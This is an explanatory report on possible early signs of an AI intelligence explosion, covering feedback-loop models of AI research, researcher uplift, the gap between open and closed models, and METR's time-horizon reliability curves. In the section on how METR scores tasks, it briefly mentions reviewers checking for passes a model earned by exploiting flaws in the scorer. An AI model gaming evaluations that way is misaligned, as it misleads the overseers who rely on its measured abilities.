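# Reliability on Long Tasks and the Open-Model Gap as Early Signs of an AI Intelligence Explosion

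## What an intelligence explosion is and what would count as an early sign

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI that improves AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The idea is more than sixty years old, but nobody has observed such a period, and researchers disagree about whether one can happen. If one began, signs should appear before it became obvious. They could show up in how often AI systems fail on long tasks, how far the models anyone can download trail the best ones, and the internal records of AI companies. How much warning these signs give depends on what else could cause them.

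### Good's argument and its descendants

The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that whoever could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably, at many times the expense, build one with that of a human baby, and for a little more money reach "the baby Newton and better". People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

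Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the version of the idea that people still quote. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that the argument depends heavily on a step Good left implicit, which is that the design process repeats. The first system builds a second, which is better at design and builds a third, and so on.

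"Unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to show that the explosion need not follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may stall for lack of something that clever machines cannot supply by themselves, such as computing hardware.

In September 2026, 22 researchers backed the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and they wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). In their account, AI systems enlarge the effective workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce produces better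 AI systems, which enlarge it again. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better algorithm in its own research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

They weigh this against four frictions: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time. They conclude that the existing evidence leaves open a coherent path to an explosion. In their judgment, productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger one, but newer systems are probably getting close. Many informed people are more sceptical. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) made a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the day before the paper appeared. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and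 Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than staff at the leading companies.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, because writers use "intelligence explosion" for events of very different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. That is a property of an equation, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, mean a century of technological progress in a decade, across all of science. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, 53% of respondents gave at least even odds to a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, according to the Future of Life Institute.

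Technology as a whole could lag AI by years, so neither of those broader definitions helps much in spotting the onset. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress in months or less, which is easier to check against dates, but they concede that defining the event precisely remains an unsolved problem. What counts as "a year's worth of progress" depends on the scale used to measure it.

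### Help, speed-up and feedback

People often confuse the claims that AI helps with AI research, that AI speeds up AI progress, and that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups.

AI has been helping with AI research for years. Ord's examples include a 2016 project in which AI found better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. The help is now far larger, and AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. But a researcher who writes code four times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. People disagree about how much faster individuals must work before the whole field moves twice as fast. Anthropic estimates that it would take roughly ten times the gain it observes among its own staff, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers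 a guess that people working about five times faster would be enough.

A speed-up is usually expressed as an acceleration factor, the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in some earlier reference period. If AI tools raised that factor to two and it stayed there, ten years of progress at the earlier rate would take five. That would matter a great deal to almost everyone, but it would still fall well short of an explosion.

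Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI alone is enough to keep progress accelerating, with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. Progress would keep getting faster even if the numbers of researchers and chips were frozen. In reality companies keep adding chips, so an observed acceleration may not be self-sustaining. A software-driven explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, but such an acceleration can also fade after a while. Full automation of research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either, because a company that handed all of its research to machines could still slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them.

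The popular term "recursive self-improvement" blurs these distinctions. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found people using it for any feedback from AI to AI research, for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and for research done without humans. Given the same data, one person can therefore say that recursive self-improvement has arrived and another that it is far off, and both can be right under their own definitions.

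### How companies build models and what they release

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, software repeatedly shows the model a piece of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In a later stage, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the software adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to success more likely. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, can take three months or more.

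Compute is the computing power that companies divide between training new models, running finished ones and testing research ideas. The portion used to test ideas is called experiment compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Both trends began long before AI gave researchers any serious help, so rapid progress by itself is weak evidence that AI is driving it.

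A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real software project and a real bug report, and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of AI's role in the company's research, reports that scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning that further improvement in the models hardly changes the score.

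An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its owner controls. The open-model gap is the distance between the best open models and the best closed ones. There is a theoretical reason to watch this gap, since Ord expects self-improvement to widen the leader's advantage over a rival a few months behind.

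Outsiders, however, can compare only the best released models. Companies also have internal models, which they use before release or instead of releasing them. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before the public saw it, and Anthropic's charts show a period of internal access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. They usually cited competitive advantage and scarce compute, while those who expected public release cited the need for revenue. The group is small and self-selected (182 researchers received an invitation), so the interviews are better evidence of how insiders reason than of how likely the outcome is.

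### What a good early signal needs

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes early enough, and specifically enough, to warn of an event before it is obvious. Early warning of an intelligence explosion is hard to get because progress could accelerate quickly. In one calculation by Chan and colleagues, which assumes full automation and no bottlenecks, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. A quarterly statistic would yield six readings in that time, and an analyst could easily mistake the first two for noise.

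The indicator should also raise few false alarms and miss few real events, but these two aims conflict. An analyst who treats every bend in a curve as a warning will miss few real events but raise constant false alarms. Saturated benchmarks have the opposite problem. They can hide real events, because scores near the maximum stay flat however fast the models improve.

Measurements can also be gamed, even without bad faith. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat tests of research skill as leading indicators, since a model must be able to do the work before a company can hand it over. But they warn that test questions leak into training data, results vary with the software around the model, companies may leave out weak scores, and real research is messier than any test of it. They conclude that no single measurement is enough, but that several together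 can make up for each other's weaknesses. Company statistics can mislead too. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Outsiders must also be able to see the signal, which conflicts with the other requirements. Anyone can run a public benchmark, but Anthropic acknowledges that these benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. AI companies hold the records that could show this, and they decide what to publish.

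The hardest requirement for an early sign is that it distinguish AI-driven acceleration from acceleration with other causes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. A new training method devised by humans could explain the entire speed-up. AI assistance with research could too in principle, though less plausibly for 2024, and the index alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

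### How far a signal should move an estimate

Probability theory gives this last requirement an exact form. Good would have approved: he was a Bayesian, someone who starts from a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives, and Gizmodo relates that he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could change his mind. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio:

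likelihood ratio = (probability of the signal if AI is accelerating progress) ÷ (probability of the signal if it is not)

To update, multiply the old odds by this ratio. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a signal appears in 80% of worlds with AI-driven acceleration and in 40% of worlds without it, and suppose an observer starts out thinking acceleration 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. In a thousand imaginary worlds the counts come out like this:

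| Invented example | Signal appears | Signal absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven acceleration | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No AI-driven acceleration | 320 | 480 | 800 |

The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 40, or 2, so seeing the signal doubles the odds of an acceleration from 1:4 to 1:2 and raises its probability from 20% to 33%. The signal appears in four out of five accelerating worlds, but two thirds of the worlds that show it are not accelerating. Its absence is more informative, since only 40 of the 520 worlds without the signal, about 8%, are accelerating.

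How rarely a signal appears without acceleration can matter more than how often it appears with it. A signal that appeared in only 40% of accelerating worlds but in 5% of the others would have a ratio of 8 and would lift the same observer from 20% to 67%. Adding a second signal with a ratio of 2 would double the odds again only if it were independent of the first, and signals in AI seldom are. A bigger training budget can raise several benchmark scores at once, so counting each score as separate evidence overstates the case. The table also considers only AI-driven acceleration, which may not lead to an explosion. If one in three such accelerations became an explosion (another invented figure), the observer's 33% would imply an 11% chance of an explosion.

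For real signals, the two probabilities are hard to estimate. No one has observed an intelligence explosion, so the probability of seeing a given signal during one has to come from theoretical models of how research responds when AI does more of it. The probability of seeing the signal without one has to come from experience with ordinary progress. Measurements of the tasks that models complete describe the signal, and trend statistics help distinguish a real change in the trend from noise. The gap between open and closed models is evidence of whether the leaders are pulling away, and companies' internal records are evidence of the cause. Past forecasts give some idea of how often people were wrong when they treated such signals as a warning.

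## What models of AI research predict for the data

In most models of accelerating AI research, AI speeds up the research while further improvements get harder to find. Better algorithms let a company run a more capable model, or more copies of an existing one, on the same hardware and use them for the next round of research. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether this feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

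Both effects are measurable in principle. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. The growing difficulty can be measured by how much more work each such reduction takes than the one before.

### The returns parameter

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a hypothetical example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and each paper represents a fixed amount of progress. The first two papers take two months and double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers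 write in four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce doubles each time.

If the requirement grows by half each time, from 2 papers to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, though nobody knows how far off they are.

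The returns parameter, r, puts this into one number. It is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative effort spent on research doubles. A single software doubling therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, each software doubling also doubles the workforce, which gives:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

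When r is 1, this ratio is 1 and software grows exponentially. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. When r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and progress accelerates even if no outside input grows.

The assumption of full automation matters because, while humans do the research, even an r of 3 would not cause runaway progress. The number of human researchers depends on hiring and does not double when software does. But r still governs progress before full automation, so researchers can estimate it then by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows.

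Eth and Davidson take most of their estimates from Epoch AI. The estimate for computer vision, which uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort, has a median of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in neighbouring fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards, by as much as a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run and perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, since the historical gains all came while researchers had more computing power every year. The final range has 1 in the middle, and the adjustments are judgment calls about as large as the quantity in dispute.

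Even in the unfavourable case, software improves quickly at first. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold within a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be close to the current yearly improvement in the best systems, including gains from hardware. A company could therefore automate all of its research, freeze its hardware and see roughly the old trend for a year, even though each doubling was taking longer than the last.

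### How strong the loop is today

AI does only part of the research at present, so r has to share the stage with a second quantity, the amount of extra research effort that a software gain brings back. Cunningham and colleagues write the strength of the loop as a product:

loop strength = (return to research) × (gain in research effort per capability point) × (capability points gained from better algorithms)

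Acceleration is self-sustaining when the product of the three factors exceeds 1. The first factor is essentially r. The other two together give the share of each software gain that returns as research effort. Full automation in Eth and Davidson's model is equivalent to setting that share at 100%.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From the relation between training compute and ECI scores, they infer that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 points, and a tenfold gain about 15. The loop then sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

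Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies of AI's effect on programmers had found no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points works out at the 9%. At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published by METR, two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

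The 15% threshold applies to the next gain, not the total so far. Researchers who already work ten times as fast as before, but gain only 5% from each further point, are below the threshold. Researchers with a modest total gain could be above it if each new model helped them much more than the last. A single figure for how much AI helps therefore cannot show whether a company is above the threshold.

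A feedback loop can also be strong in one part of AI research and blocked in another. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, after which the total can barely fall until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely. They also expect acceleration to come first in tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, so progress on coding benchmarks could speed up while broader ability improves at its old pace.

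Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to make better models. This loop can accelerate capability growth even if AI contributes nothing to research.

### Delay and false calm

Loop strength gives no dates. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a clock to a similar threshold. The central quantity works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

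R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is the boost that better AI could give later research without bottlenecks, and χ is the fraction of that boost that survives review, testing, training and deployment into the next model. The denominator, σ, is the rate at which research gets harder as capability advances. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R exceeds 1, but its effects die away if R is below 1.

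In the basic version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A well-funded field can move fast while R is below 1, and progress can still be at an ordinary pace when R has just risen above 1.

How ordinary growth looks just above the threshold depends partly on the delay between an improvement and the resulting gain in research productivity. For an invented example, suppose R is 1.1, the delay is half a year, and a disturbance to research would otherwise fade over about a year. Under Burtsev's formula, the effect of an extra improvement then grows by about 6% a year and takes almost eleven years to double. Far above the threshold, the delay limits how fast the effect can grow. If R is 2 and the delay is still half a year, the effect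 cannot double more than once every six months, however much research the company does.

Companies may be able to shorten the delay. Training a frontier model takes months, but Eth and Davidson point out that a company with a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could make the run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a bigger model.

Burtsev's simulations show that a period of fast progress is weak evidence of which regime produced it. With no feedback, the simulated field takes 24 years to get halfway to an assumed ceiling on capability. Feedback that never crosses the threshold of R = 1 cuts this to about 21 years. In a third run, R rises modestly above 1 and falls back below it before the halfway point, but the field still gets there in about 13 years. Nobody has measured the parameters, so Burtsev chose them to illustrate different behaviours, and these times are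 not forecasts.

### Labour and compute

Researchers have to test their ideas, and that takes experiment compute. Economists combine inputs like these in a production function, an equation that gives the output for any quantity of each input. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) uses one credited to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

All three quantities are multiples of their earlier values. AI enters the model through labour, as "researcher uplift", which is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective output of human AI researchers. If compute is unchanged, an uplift of 2 makes research 1.46 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 doubles its speed.

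But compute usually changes. Kwa estimates that it triples every year, which by itself multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of two. Crediting the whole speedup to AI would overestimate the feedback loop. These are Kwa's own views, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

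The equation is a Cobb–Douglas function, in which enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general form that also allows the two inputs to be complements. If they are complements and compute is fixed, even unlimited labour can speed up research only so far. The similarly titled *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates this ceiling using a range of economic estimates of how easily one input can replace the other. The ceiling ranges from about 2 to about 100 times the current speed, and a value that Epoch AI has used gives 6 times. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the right value for AI from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

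Early data will also do little to distinguish Cobb–Douglas from the version with a ceiling of 6. If labour and compute carry equal weight, an uplift of 2 speeds up research by a factor of 1.41 under Cobb–Douglas and 1.38 under the version with the ceiling. No existing measurement could detect that difference. At an uplift of 10, the factors are 3.2 and 2.4, a difference large enough to notice.

### From faster progress back to uplift

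METR had reported that capability progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the previous year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, works backwards from this speedup to calculate how large the uplift to researchers must be if AI is the cause.

Overall progress comes from better algorithms and bigger training runs. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. If training runs keep growing at the same rate, doubling overall progress from two units to four requires algorithms to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. The required speedup is smaller if algorithms contributed more than half of the progress to begin with. Cotra settles on a factor of 2 to 3.

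This first step is sensitive to the inputs. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, the required factor is 3.4, outside Cotra's range. But the highest estimates of algorithmic progress, 10-fold a year, lower the factor to about 2.7.

Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Research speed then rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Kwa's figure of 3.5 is lower mainly because it is for doubling research speed, whereas Cotra's is for doubling capability progress as a whole, including the part from bigger training runs.

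The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept up the old pace despite the rising difficulty by hiring and adding compute. At the new pace, researchers use up the easy gains faster, but the number of humans grows no faster than before, so uplift has to keep rising just to hold that pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the required uplift is about 10, but says that substantially more or less is plausible. Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. This is usually more than they would gain if each researcher became a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

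Running the first two steps forwards shows how weakly uplift comes through in a capability trend. Here algorithms and training compute contribute equally at the start, and nothing has yet become harder to find:

| Researcher uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 3 times | 2 times |

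If an index had been rising 12 points a year (a round number for illustration) and AI then doubled every researcher's output, the index would be little more than a point above its old trend after six months. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so a single release coming slightly early or late could hide the effect. Because uplift has to be large before it visibly changes the trend, measurements of researchers' work should give earlier warning than measurements of the models they build.

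The same reasoning implies that a one-off rise in uplift speeds up progress only temporarily. If uplift jumps to 4 and stays there, the easy gains run out sooner, and the pace drifts back towards what growth in staff and compute can support. The models remain better than they would have been, but the trend returns to its former slope.

### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects progress that would be incredibly fast for nearly any other technology. But Naam argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam considers AI superhuman at narrow tasks, but says that real research is harder than the benchmarks and that the impressive figures companies publish run into sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources.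 Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing, in which case researchers could use AI heavily without progress accelerating at all.

Naam's chart of loop strength draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures make the loop too weak by a factor of less than two. Modest changes to the inputs can account for the difference between that and Naam's range of 5 to 10. Cunningham and colleagues treat the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported as a fourfold gain in research effort, though they acknowledge that labour is only part of what research needs. With compute held fixed, Greenblatt's production function converts the reported gain to 2.1, which makes the loop about 3 times too weak. If staff also overestimated their gains and the true uplift was between 1.6 and 2.4, the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak.

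These calculations all set the return to research at 1. A return a little above 3 would make the loop self-sustaining even after the conversion through the production function. Eth and Davidson's wider range of 1 to 4 includes such a value, but their range for fixed hardware does not. Recent compute use, however, suggests a lower return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, and Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their estimate. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return has fallen below 1 unless algorithms are also improving much faster.

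Naam and those who expect a runaway disagree largely about the size of researcher uplift, the return to research, and how well labour can substitute for compute. They also disagree about whether to trust averages. The 9% figure averages the gain over more than a year of models, and if most of the gain came from the latest few, the loop is now stronger than any average shows. Cotra, writing six weeks after Naam and with knowledge of METR's finding, puts the uplift at about 10 and argues from its trend. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and asks for better data.

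Some sceptics doubt that the inputs will stay constant as automation spreads. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction and repetition grow as companies add agents and compute, which in Burtsev's terms means that χ falls as a rises. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI performs every task anyone can specify, because humans will still do the hard-to-formalise work that joins the tasks together. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster.

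### What each outcome would look like

The models allow for three broad outcomes, depending on what happens to the acceleration factor after it first rises. In a temporary boost, it falls back to around 1. In a steady acceleration, it settles at a higher level, such as 2. In a runaway, it keeps rising with each generation of AI models. All three begin with the same upward bend, so only later measurements can distinguish them.

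Recent growth in time horizons may be an example of a boost. A time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. The faster growth would then be a boost from a new training method, and would not require AI to have sped up research.

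Slower growth in compute could also hide a real acceleration. If AI began to speed up research at the same time, the two effects could cancel and leave the trend in time horizons unchanged. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that growth in compute has driven the growth of time horizons. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, their model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

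The predicted open-model gap depends on how freely improvements spread between laboratories. In one of Burtsev's simulations, most gains stay inside separate laboratories, and the leader gradually pulls away. In another, no laboratory can sustain the loop by itself, but they learn so much from one another that the field as a whole can. A narrow gap therefore doesn't rule out acceleration.

The automation share, the fraction of AI research and development that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision, is limited in a different way because it cannot rise above 100%, even if AI progress continues after that point.

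| Indicator | Temporary boost | Steady acceleration | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Grow faster for a while, then at the old rate from a higher level | Double at a shorter interval, which then stays constant | Double at ever shorter intervals, until testers run out of long enough tasks |
| Capability indices | Rise steeply, then resume the old slope; coding and mathematics may bend alone | Follow a steeper straight line | Curve upwards across successive generations, even without faster growth in compute |
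| Open-model gap | Widens, then narrows as other developers adopt the new methods | Widens in index points, then levels off if open developers speed up too | Keeps widening if the leader's gains stay private; may stay narrow if they spread |
| Automation share | Rises, but further increases no longer speed up progress | Rises along with uplift, which grows just enough to offset harder research | Approaches 100%, while each capability gain adds more research effort than the last |

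## Reliability curves and how a time horizon is read from them

METR infers a model's time horizon from its passes and failures on a couple of hundred tasks. It fits a reliability curve to these results, which plots the model's probability of success against the length of the task, and reads the horizon off the curve. Two models can share a 50% horizon and still differ widely in how often they fail at short tasks, and those failures matter to anyone who wants to hand over long stretches of research without supervision.

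### From timed humans to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One of the longer ones, which takes about eight hours, requires a thirtyfold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

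To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These professionals are new to the task, which can make them much slower. When METR had contractors fix issues in its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Task length measures difficulty for humans and has little to do with how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

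Many of the task lengths are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version with 228 tasks, includes 31 that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting them would raise models' horizons by 28–47% but hardly change how fast horizons grow.

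The model then attempts each task six to eight times, inside a program that lets it run commands and use tools. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR's reviewers look for passes that the model got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which looks like a falling S when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of human time:

success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

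Here t is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure chooses h and β for each model so that the curve matches that model's passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an h of one hour and a β of 1, the curve passes through 80% at 15 minutes and 20% at four hours. If β were 0.5, the model would reach 80% only on tasks of less than four minutes.

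Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β), and the 99% horizon is h × (1/99)^(1/β). Because h and β determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that a model can get better at very hard tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has to flatten to fit the new successes.

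The formula also treats every tenfold increase in human time as the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data without that assumption and finds that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons could rise rapidly between 2 and 30 minutes even if models were improving no faster than before.

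A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with a mechanism behind it. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies when things fail, calls this a constant hazard. The agent's success rate then halves with each further stretch of length h, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

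S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, and h is again the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time completes a two-day task a quarter of the time. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent must succeed at all of them.

The 80% horizon is the task length t at which 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, where h is the 50% horizon. This gives t/h = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32. For 99% reliability, the ratio is 0.0145, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

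The model has one free parameter where METR's has two, so it makes a prediction that can be tested against METR's figures. It did fairly well when Ord tested it on AI models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For later AI models, the figures here are those METR first published. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both horizons for that model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the half-life model held |
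|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 03 min | 0.07 | 4 h 40 min |

GPT-5's result alone would not be enough to reject the model, since METR's 95% interval for its 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is even less precise, with Blockchain News reporting an interval of 6 to 98 hours around its 50% horizon. But all four ratios are below 0.32, and the two latest are far below it.

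In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent which gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute. He drew on a re-analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k), which adds an exponent k to the half-life formula so that the risk of failure can change during the task. The curve is the same as the half-life model when k is 1, and the risk falls over time when k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically near 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37.

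That conclusion does not follow from the curve, because tasks differ. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers. Its success rate halves with every 10 minutes of task length on the first kind, and with every 10 hours on the second. Within any one task, the risk of failure per minute is constant. Yet the average success rate is 47.4% on one-hour tasks and 43.5% on two-hour tasks. It falls by about 53 percentage points over the first hour and only about four over the second, which makes the second hour look much less risky. The fall slows because the agent already fails nearly all tasks of the first kind at one hour, so almost all its remaining successes are on the second kind.

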